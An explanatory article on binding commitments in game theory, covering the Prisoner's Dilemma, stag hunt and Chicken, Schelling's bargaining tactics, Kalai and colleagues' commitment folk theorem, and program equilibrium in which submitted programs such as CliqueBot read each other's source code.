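# Do binding commitments make game-theoretic dilemmas easy, and can agents know each other's programs?

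## What is a dilemma in game theory, and what makes a commitment binding?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists learned of it mainly from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and researchers have since applied it to bargaining, voting, arms control and animal behaviour. One of its best-known lessons is that people who each make the best choice for themselves can all end up worse off than they need be. Social scientists call such situations social dilemmas. An old and simple proposal for escaping them is to let the parties bind themselves in advance.

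### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The normal form, the simplest description of a game, lists the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Players choose without seeing each other's choices. A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason, so it need not represent money or selfish advantage. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, also allows mixed strategies, in which a player picks among actions with fixed probabilities and values the result by its average payoff.

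In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor tells each that if only one of them confesses, the one who confesses will go free and the other will get a long sentence. If both confess, both will get early parole. If both stay silent, both will get only a token sentence. Staying silent is cooperating, and confessing is defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker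 added the prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists.

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defection is the best reply (the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does) in both cases, by a margin of 1. One strategy strictly dominates another if it yields a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way.

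Two players who reason this way get 0 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one. Yet both players would have received 2 if they had both cooperated. A change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, and an outcome that allows no such change is Pareto optimal. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes in the table that is not Pareto optimal. Talking beforehand does not help, because two prisoners who have agreed to stay silent still face the same payoffs when they return to their cells.

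There is also a floor below which no player need go. Imagine an opponent who cares about nothing except keeping a player's payoff low, and a player who replies as well as possible. The payoff that results is the player's minmax value:

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the strategies, mixed ones included, of the player and the opponent, and u₁ is the player's payoff. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, call an outcome individually rational if it gives every player at least this much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the most hostile thing an opponent can do is defect, the best reply is to defect too, and the floor is 0. Mutual cooperation clears it. The lone cooperator's −1 does not, and a player can always avoid it by defecting.

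### The stag hunt and Chicken

Not every dilemma has this structure. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt stag they get 3 each. A hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone brings 0. Neither strategy dominates, since the best reply to stag is stag and the best reply to hare is hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, although the second leaves each of them 1 short of what they could have had. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 2/3. At that rate hunting stag pays 2 on average, the same as a hare.)

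Stag hunts fail because of what the players expect from each other. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, imagines two islands whose inhabitants play such a game every day, with the same payoffs on both islands. On one island people expect friendliness from each other and prosper, and on the other they expect aggression and stay poor. A person on the poor island who acts as if living on the rich one only loses more. But if everyone's expectations change at once, the better equilibrium lasts without enforcement.

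Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. If both yield, they get 2 each. If one insists and the other yields, the insister gets 3 and the yielder 1. If both insist, they get 0. Each player's best reply is the opposite of what the other does, so the game has two equilibria without randomising, and each driver prefers the one in which only they insist. Both yielding is Pareto optimal but unstable, because either driver could gain 1 by insisting. In the mixed equilibrium, each insists half the time, so they average 1.5 each and crash in one encounter out of four. Myerson uses a close relative of this game to model property. Two people stand near a valuable object, and each either claims it or defers. The one whom both expect to claim it is in effect the owner.

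| Game | Both cooperate, hunt stag or yield | Only one does (that player's payoff first) | Neither does | Equilibria without randomising | Minmax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | Both defect | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | Both stag; both hare | 2 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | One insists and the other yields, either way round | 1 |

### Binding oneself

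The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea of commitment its modern form. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling describes a class of tactics whose essence is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea had come earlier, in graduate school, from reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book rather than the book itself.

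In the central example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I will go no higher" achieves little, because the seller knows it is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. The buyer's statement is now true, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

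This works only if the buyer cannot get out of the bet. Schelling notes that the seller might look up the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, while threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. If that approach succeeds, the haggling starts again where it left off. The seller must also know about the bet before settling on a position. Suppose that the two bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its author from the moment of signing. Each may then sign before the other's letter arrives, and they end up bound to incompatible prices with no sale. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, condense the two requirements into a sentence: a commitment has to be irreversible, and the player has to communicate it reliably to the rival. (How reliably is a disputed matter, since observation is seldom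 free of error.)

Chicken illustrates both conditions. In the standard example, which Collins gives in *Strategic moves and commitment*, one driver removes the steering wheel. The other driver now chooses between yielding for 1 and crashing for 0, and yields, so the driver without a wheel gets 3. They may still crash if the other driver hasn't noticed or suspects there is a spare wheel, and they will certainly crash if both drivers have removed their wheels.

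A binding commitment is a restriction on one's later action that one cannot undo. A commitment device is whatever carries out that restriction, such as an agent with fixed instructions, a contract or a computer program. Schelling's examples are mostly political. Union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the leaders could not accept a lower offer even if they wanted to, and a government negotiates under a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or uncertain.

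### Plans, threats, promises and reputations

In ordinary speech, "commitment" can mean several things that may not bind anyone, the weakest of which is a plan. A strategy in the normal form is already a plan of action for every contingency the player might observe, but a player can abandon a plan when the time comes to act. For example, nothing stops a prisoner who plans to stay silent from changing their mind.

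Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reserves the word "threat" for declaring that, if the other party misbehaves, one will do something one would at that point prefer not to do. In Chicken, "if you insist, so will I" is a threat, because the speaker gets 0 by carrying it out and would get 1 by yielding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "if you defect, so will I" is only what Schelling calls a warning, because defecting is the speaker's best reply anyway.

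"If you cooperate, so will I" is a promise, and keeping it means accepting a payoff of 2 when 3 is available. Schelling suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release at will. The house buyer's bet, by contrast, works only if the seller cannot release the buyer from it. The power to promise is useful even though it looks like a burden. Schelling observes that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, and that nobody would lend to them without it. Threats and promises are hard to separate in practice, and Schelling ends by treating them as names for two aspects of one tactic. Stating a threat or a promise does not make it binding. Each needs to be backed by a conditional commitment, in which a player's action depends on what the other player does or has committed to. Kalai and colleagues give the example of shops that advertise a price and commit to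 matching any competitor's.

A player can stake a reputation on keeping a threat or promise. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so a reputation makes cooperation the better choice only if defecting would destroy it and it is worth more than 1. Reputation also works only if outsiders learn both what the player pledged and what the player then did, as Schelling stresses. A reputation can support a commitment without making it binding, because the player can still sacrifice the reputation when the prize is large enough.

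### Two branches of the theory, and the claim between them

Game theorists long distinguished cooperative from non-cooperative games by whether players can bind themselves. Nash defines a cooperative game as one in which the players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire will enforce. In Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, explains that players in cooperative games can fully commit themselves to particular strategies because they can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, while players in non-cooperative games cannot.

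The labels "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" are misleading, because players in a non-cooperative game may well cooperate. The glossary entry *Non-Cooperative Game* (2005) gives a better description, that any cooperation must be self-enforcing. An agreement to hunt stag is self-enforcing, unlike an agreement between the prisoners to stay silent. A cooperative theorist would assume that the prisoners can sign an enforceable agreement, then ask how players in general divide the gains from one. Myerson reports that Selten noticed in 1964, after reading Schelling, that the cooperative approach had assumed away the problems of commitment.

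Nash had already proposed connecting the branches by modeling the steps of a negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game, then looking for that game's equilibria. Theorists can treat commitment the same way. They start with the base game, which is the original game without any means of commitment. They then add the acts by which players bind themselves and ask what each player would do in the enlarged game. In one especially clean version, each player's move is to submit a program that reads the other player's program and then acts.

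Many writers expect the enlarged game to be much easier than the base game. EconPort's teaching module *Commitment Problems and Devices* gives a simple version of this claim, that if both prisoners could make a binding promise to stay silent, both would be sure of a shorter sentence. An online essay, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, lists enforceable contracts and players' ability to view each other's source code among the reasons an apparent Prisoner's Dilemma may really be closer to a stag hunt. Kalai and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a rich enough set of voluntary commitment devices resolves every Prisoner's Dilemma-type conflict between what is good for the players together and what each would do alone.

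All of this assumes that the players can bind themselves and that each knows what binds the other. These assumptions correspond to Schelling's two conditions, and either can fail while the other holds. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free a hostage, and a hostage who would gladly swear never to talk. They may understand each other perfectly and still find no way to make the oath binding. The two bargainers who signed their letters too soon were both bound, but neither knew that the other was. Conditional commitments require more knowledge, because a player has to know how the other's commitment would respond to every action the player could take, including those the player never takes.

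## Which dilemmas do binding commitments settle?

Suppose one player can make an irrevocable commitment before the game begins, and the other player sees exactly what it is. How much this helps depends on the game and the form of the commitment. An unconditional commitment fixes a single action, while a conditional one fixes a rule, such as matching the other player's action. The table shows the outcome when one player commits and the other chooses the best reply, with the committed player's payoff listed first. In the last column, the other player acts first and the committed player sees that action.

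| Game | Commits to cooperate, hunt stag or yield | Commits to defect, hunt hare or insist | Commits to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

### Fixing a single action

If one hunter commits to the stag, the other can get 3 by joining in or 2 by hunting a hare, so the other joins in and both get their best payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving in turn would work just as well, because the first hunter would go after the stag knowing that the second would see this and follow.

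Timing can still cause some trouble. If the hunters must each commit once, at the same time, they may both commit to hares, and neither could have gained by changing only their own commitment. Dutta and Ishii (2016) study a version in which players can rule out actions over several rounds, with the number of rounds depending on their choices. In stag hunts, the efficient outcome is then the only equilibrium outcome.

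In Chicken, a driver wins by committing to insist, as the driver who removed the steering wheel did. Schelling treats the power to commit in such games as equivalent to moving first, so if both players can commit, the one who does so sooner wins. Schelling adds that the other player still has a choice, and the commitment works only by changing what that player expects. The result is efficient, since nobody crashes. The drivers' combined payoff is 4, compared with 3 in the mixed equilibrium, where they average 1.5 each. But the driver who yields gets half a point less than in the mixed equilibrium, and no unconditional commitment leads both drivers to yield.

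In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment achieves nothing. A player who commits to cooperating gets −1, because the opponent's best reply is still to defect. Letting both players commit simultaneously doesn't help either. If both commit to cooperating, they get 2 each, but either could have had 3 by not committing and then defecting. A player who expects the other not to commit also does better by not committing. The choice of whether to commit is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four payoff pairs as the original.

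### Committing to a response

David Hume described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players take turns. One farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. The neighbour must decide today whether to help with the first harvest, and the farmer decides tomorrow whether to return the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that taking turns doesn't remove the dilemma. The farmer will have nothing to gain from helping tomorrow, so the neighbour expects no help in return and stays at home today, and both lose their harvests.

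The farmer has four possible plans: always help, never help, do as the neighbour did, or do the opposite. Without commitment, the only equilibrium is for the neighbour to stay at home and the farmer to plan never to help. Now suppose the farmer can commit to one of the plans in the neighbour's sight. If the farmer commits to always helping or to doing the opposite, the neighbour stays at home and the farmer gets −1. If the farmer commits to never helping, the farmer gets 0. If the farmer commits to doing as the neighbour did, the neighbour gets 2 for helping and 0 for staying at home. The neighbour therefore helps, the farmer returns the help, and both get 2.

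In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional commitment by one player is enough to secure mutual cooperation, provided that the other player moves first and the committed player sees the move. The first mover does not need to be bound. The second mover needs to be bound only to return cooperation, since answering defection with defection is already in its interest.

Schelling's test for whether a conditional commitment is worth having is that it must bring a better payoff than either moving first or moving second without a commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to match the other player's move brings 2, while moving first or second brings 0. In the stag hunt, moving first already brings 3, so a player doesn't need a conditional commitment. Chicken also fails the test, because matching would lead both drivers to yield, for 2 each, while a driver who is able to commit to not yielding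 can get 3.

### Ruling actions out

Many real commitments are cruder than a matching rule. A general burns the bridge behind the army, a firm builds a plant of limited capacity, or a candidate pledges not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. Each gives up some options and keeps the rest. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) work out what two players can achieve this way if neither can commit first. Each player's action is a number between 0 and 1, such as a tax rate. A player's payoff rises as the action approaches the best reply to the other's action, and falls beyond it. The players first simultaneously restrict themselves to intervals of actions. They then see both intervals, and each chooses an action within their own.

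The main result is a limit on what such commitments can do. In any equilibrium, at least one player must be making the reply they would have made with no restriction. If neither were, each would be at the edge of their own interval, wanting to go further. One of them could then have committed instead to an action slightly closer to their best reply. The other would still have been pressed against an edge and would not have moved, so the first player would have gained. Bade and colleagues also show that the players can reach every possible equilibrium outcome with a simple pair of commitments, in which one player fixes a single action and the other rules out every action on one side of their best reply to it. Allowing more rounds of restriction adds no new outcomes.

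Their example is two countries that compete for mobile capital by keeping taxes on it low. In the equilibrium of the base game, both tax too little to fund public services adequately. If one country commits by treaty to a somewhat higher rate, the other's best reply is to raise its own rate by a smaller amount, and both gain. Every outcome they can reach through such treaties is at least as good for both as the original equilibrium, but none is efficient. In general, equilibria away from the ends of the range are inefficient, except with coincidental payoffs. Even so, the published version, Bade, Haeringer and Renou's *Bilateral commitment* (2009), confirms that in some games commitments lead to outcomes that beat every equilibrium of the base game.

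The countries get some relief because a higher tax in one makes a higher tax attractive to the other, but for the prisoners, defection remains the best reply whatever the other does. (The theorems assume a continuous range of actions, so they don't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma directly, but the two-action case is easy to check because ruling out one action commits a player to the other.) The prisoners' prospects improve over several rounds. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, finds that the power to rule out strategies can bring efficiency in a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy in a repeated game specifies replies to what happened in earlier rounds, so a player can commit to a conditional response by ruling out other strategies.

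### When both players set conditions

The farmer's commitment works because there is already an action to match. If both players act at once and both make conditional commitments, the commitments may not determine what either player does. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, their actions would have to be both the same and different. If both commit to matching, they could keep their commitments by both cooperating or both defecting, and the commitments don't determine which they do.

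The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided the circle in 1971 by arranging conditional strategies in levels. The bottom level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. At the next level, one player chooses among the farmer's four plans: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. At the level above that, the other player chooses a rule that gives a response to each of those four plans, so there are sixteen possible rules. No circle can form because every rule responds only to choices from a lower level. Howard called these enlarged games metagames.

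With two such levels, a cooperative equilibrium appears. One player imitates, and the other cooperates with an imitator but defects against the remaining three plans, so both get 2. If the imitator switched to any other plan, the opponent would defect, and the imitator would get 0 or −1. If the opponent defected against the imitator, the imitator would defect too, and the opponent would get 0.

Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that metagame theory leaves the paradox unresolved, with two players who would both do better by acting irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the players would decide which level to play at and which of them should imitate, and why either should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it would be advantageous. A binding commitment removes the worry about intentions but doesn't determine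 which player imitates, and the two roles differ in Howard's scheme.

Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to let each commitment device respond to the other player's device rather than to the action that the other device produces. Each player i chooses a device from a set Dᵢ. A response function

R: D₁ × D₂ → S

then assigns one pair of actions, from the set S of all such pairs, to every pair of devices. Both devices are already on the table when the function applies, so there is always exactly one outcome.

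For the shops, this means that an advertisement must respond to the text of the competitor's advertisement. Suppose each advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. Two shops that post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50 will both sell at $450. A promise to match a posted price is equally well defined, but Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 showing that in some markets such clauses make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. The clauses then settle the sellers' dilemma at the buyers' expense. An ordinary contract has the same structure, since each party is bound by the other's signature and neither has to wait to see what the other does.

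### The divorce lawyers

A player can also commit by handing the decision to somebody else. Schelling mentions governments that conspicuously give authority to a military commander whose motives are known. In the main example from Kalai and colleagues, a couple is divorcing, and each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer or choose either action in person. The lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used above, and ignoring the lawyers' fees, the results of the sixteen combinations are as follows.

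| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | In person, cooperative | In person, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **In person, cooperative** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **In person, aggressive** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the column spouse hires a flexible lawyer, the row spouse gets 2 by doing the same, 0 by hiring a tough lawyer or being aggressive in person, and −1 by cooperating in person. If the column spouse hires a tough lawyer or is aggressive in person, the row spouse gets −1 by cooperating in person and 0 otherwise. If the column spouse cooperates in person, the row spouse gets 2 by cooperating in person and 3 otherwise. So hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the other spouse also hires one. It is therefore an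 equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and each gets 2.

The rows for the flexible and the tough lawyer differ in a single cell, and the whole benefit of the arrangement comes from that cell. A spouse who replaces a flexible lawyer with a tough one hopes to raise their payoff from 2 to 3. But the other side's lawyer responds by becoming aggressive, so the spouse gets 0. The spouses have the same role, and neither has to move first.

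In the table, a flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards a spouse who comes without a lawyer and means to cooperate, which seems harsh. But Kalai and colleagues require of the devices that nobody can see in advance what a player who has declined to commit will do, so the lawyer must treat cooperative and aggressive unrepresented spouses alike. If the lawyer cooperated with both, a spouse could dismiss their own lawyer, act aggressively and get a payoff of 3, so the cooperative outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

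### The commitment folk theorem

In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai and colleagues make the same condition part of what they mean by voluntary commitment. For every action in the base game, each player must have a neutral device that plays that action whatever device the other player has chosen. The other player's device must respond in the same way to all the neutral devices, so it cannot detect which action is coming. A player can thus always play the base game as if nobody had offered any devices. Without this requirement the result would be trivial, because a designer could take away the option of defecting. The paper contrasts its approach with a "brute force" one, in which an outside authority designs a new game and requires everybody to play it.

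The theorem also uses correlated strategies, which are probability distributions over combinations of actions. Flipping one coin to decide which of two drivers yields is a correlated strategy. Each driver flipping a separate coin is a special case in which the two actions are independent. A set of devices is complete for a game if, for every individually rational correlated strategy, some Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, possibly one in which players randomise, gives the players the same payoffs.

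The theorem then takes one sentence. For any finite two-person game, there is a complete voluntary space of commitment devices.

Game theorists call this kind of result a "folk theorem", meaning that every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium. The original folk theorem concerns games that patient players repeat indefinitely, where the fear of later punishment supports cooperation. Kalai and colleagues obtain the same set of payoffs in a game played only once, using a single set of commitment devices for all of them. They extend the argument to more than two players, provided that the players who punish a deviation can coordinate.

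### Why (5, 5) needs a lottery

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single pair of actions is efficient and treats both players alike, so lawyers or a contract can secure it directly. Some games have no such pair, such as fight-or-relinquish, an example from Kalai and colleagues.

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting strictly dominates relinquishing and guarantees each player at least 2. No single outcome gives both players more than 2, but they would average 5 each if a fair coin flip decided which one fights while the other relinquishes. They need such a lottery if they play only once, whereas in a repeated game they could take turns.

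If each player independently fights with probability p, each averages 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which peaks at 3.125 when p is 5/8. They can't do better this way because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. The original version of program equilibrium, by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, reaches the same 3.125 in a related game, for the same reason. To do better, the players need one random draw that governs both actions, and they need to be sure that neither can rig it.

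A jointly controlled lottery meets both needs without an outside mediator. In the proof of the theorem, a device consists of the name of a correlated strategy, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same correlated strategy, the response function adds their two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to determine which pair of actions the devices play. If the players name different strategies, or if either names none, both devices play their fallback actions.

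For (5, 5), both players name the even lottery between the two cells. Each submits a number, and the first player fights if the fractional part of the sum is below one half. Otherwise the second fights. With 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so the first player fights and gets 10. If the second player picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part is also uniformly random whatever the first submits, so the first cannot improve the odds. The same holds with the roles reversed. If a player refuses the lottery, the other falls back to fighting, and the refuser gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5. The commitment must still bind after the draw, because the loser would then rather fight for 2 than relinquish for 0.

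Kalai and colleagues describe a more everyday version for dividing something indivisible, such as the custody of a child. Suppose that the parent who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2, and that both get 0 if they make the same choice. They sign a contract under which each hands in a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first parent insists and the second yields. If not, they do the reverse. A parent who picks either number with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other picks. Instead of using envelopes, each parent could openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody else can tell which it is until that parent reveals the factors.

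Randomness also matters for punishment, which complete visibility would weaken. In a variation on fight-or-relinquish, one player is a trend setter, who does better when the two choose different styles, and the other is a copier, who does better when they choose the same one. If they fail to agree on a lottery, each holds the other down to an average of 2 by choosing a style at random. If the copier's device could read which style the trend setter's device was about to fall back on, it would choose the same style every time, and the copier would get 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore make the devices visible to each other only as far as the agreement requires, so that neither can react to the other's fallback action.

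All of these examples assume that both players know everything relevant about the game. Devices can also help when they don't, as Kalai and colleagues show with an example about buried treasure. The treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and digging it up takes two people. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own home. They cannot talk, and without devices they can meet at the right place at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose each player can choose between two devices. The stubborn device stays at its player's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. If each player uses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

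### An efficient equilibrium exists

Kalai and colleagues warn that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be "natural" in real life. They leave open whether the players could make the devices or would need someone else to supply them. Some of their examples are close to ordinary practice. For example, a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office can each sign any contract from a stack, and the sale goes ahead only if they sign the same one, which they can easily arrange by talking first. But the full theorem needs infinitely many devices for all but a very narrow class of games, although a finite list covers every lottery whose probabilities are multiples of some fixed fraction. For (5, 5) that fraction is one half, and two numbers per player are enough.

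Binding commitments can settle such dilemmas in the sense that an efficient equilibrium exists. For every finite two-player game, some set of voluntary commitment devices has an efficient equilibrium in which each player gets at least what they could have secured alone. But the same devices may also allow inefficient equilibria. In the divorce example, if both spouses have hired tough lawyers, each gets 0, and neither can do better by changing lawyers unilaterally.

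## How does submitting a program commit the programmer?

Kalai and colleagues define commitment devices by how they respond to one another, but don't specify what the devices would be made of. A computer program is a natural candidate because it fixes a response to every input in advance, and another program can read its text. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) takes this dual role of programs, as instructions and as text, from John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design.

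Tennenholtz gives the example of two programmers who use the same computer. Each has some private disk space and can open it to public use. Both are better off if both open their space than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each programmer hands in a program that makes the choice for them. The computer gives each program the text of the other and runs both.

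### The program game

Take any base game with two players and payoff functions u₁ and u₂. Let PROG₁ and PROG₂ be the sets of programs that the players may submit. Every program takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. If the players submit prog₁ and prog₂, the first player's action is prog₁(prog₂), which means the output of prog₁ when its input is the text of prog₂. The second player's action is prog₂(prog₁). As Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes it, player i's payoff is then

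uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)).

This enlarged game is called a program game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of submitted programs where neither programmer gains by switching alone. The original actions are still available, since a player can submit a program that ignores its input and always defects. Neither program has to wait for the other to act, because each responds to the other's text, which already exists.

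### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The standard program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of copies. If both programmers submit it, each program finds that the texts match, and both cooperate. The table shows what a programmer can get if the other has submitted CliqueBot.

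| Program submitted | Its action | CliqueBot's action | Payoff to its programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| A different program that defects | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| A different program that cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | −1 |

A program that randomises gets between −1 and 0, so every switch lowers the payoff by at least 2. A more sophisticated program does no better, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that could predict CliqueBot's action perfectly.

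CliqueBot guarantees that its programmer is never the lone cooperator, but it is not the best choice against every opponent. If the opponent always defects, then always defecting is a best reply, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. An opponent could also cooperate only with the exact text of a program that always defects. Against that opponent, submitting that program yields 3 and submitting CliqueBot yields 0.

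The words "this one" in CliqueBot's rule require the program to refer to its own text. In Tennenholtz's programming language, the computer supplies each program with its own text as well as its opponent's, so the program can compare the two with a single instruction. If the computer supplies only the opponent's text, the program needs another way to refer to itself. It cannot contain a full quotation of its own text, because the quotation would have to include itself, and so on.

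*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) solves this with a text in two parts. (This is J. V. Howard, not the Nigel Howard of the metagames.) The first part contains instructions, and the second repeats them in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words and that the rest is the same words in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the whole program passes both checks, even though the quotation covers only the first part. Howard also wrote a version in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and a final line that marks the end. The program goes through its data twice, first to check the opponent's instructions and then to check the opponent's data. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a quine.

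Howard compares this kind of recognition to the green-beard effect in biology. Suppose a gene gives its carriers a green beard and also makes them help anyone else who has one. A mutant that has the beard but doesn't help others could exploit those that do. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because it checks for the whole program, including the part that cooperates.

### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

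The economist R. Preston McAfee had the result first, in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. McAfee stated it in terms of recursion theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can compute. Howard reached it independently and learned of McAfee's paper only when the 1988 article was about to go to print.

Howard wanted to clarify Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. Howard replaced the players with programs, which need not be rational, and borrowed Ken Binmore's idea of players with a full description of themselves written on their foreheads. Howard then imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other once. With five copies of the matching program, five programs that always defect, and the payoffs used above, each defector would get 0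 over its nine games, and each matching program would get 8 from its four games against copies.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* extended the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games. He allowed any program that a general-purpose computer could run, and gave each player a default action in case their program never finished. Oesterheld credits both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with folk theorems for program games. Tennenholtz contributed the name "program equilibrium", an exact grammar for the permitted programs, and a theorem that covers randomised actions and any number of players. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) instead credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

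### Tennenholtz's theorem and its limits

Tennenholtz's theorem states that the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. "Feasible" here covers only payoffs that the players can produce by each choosing an action or randomising independently.

The proof generalises CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists an action for each player and, for each player, the actions the others would take to hold that player down to the minmax value. The computer gives each program its player's identity. If all the programs match, each plays its own player's action. If one differs, the others play the listed punishment for the player who submitted it.

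In Chicken, for example, the text could be "yield to a copy, insist against anything else". Two copies yield and get 2 each, which no unconditional commitment could achieve. A programmer who submits a different program faces one that insists, and gets at most 1. Another text could make the first player insist and the second yield, since identical programs can still assign the players different roles.

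The theorem needs only programs that compare files, so Tennenholtz's language has no loops and every program finishes. That restriction also rules out working out what an unfamiliar program would do. In a richer language, two programs might each run the other to see its action, and neither would ever finish. Such languages need an extra rule. Tennenholtz would admit only programs that reach an action whatever program they face, Howard sets a time limit, and Oesterheld suggests treating a program that never finishes as defecting.

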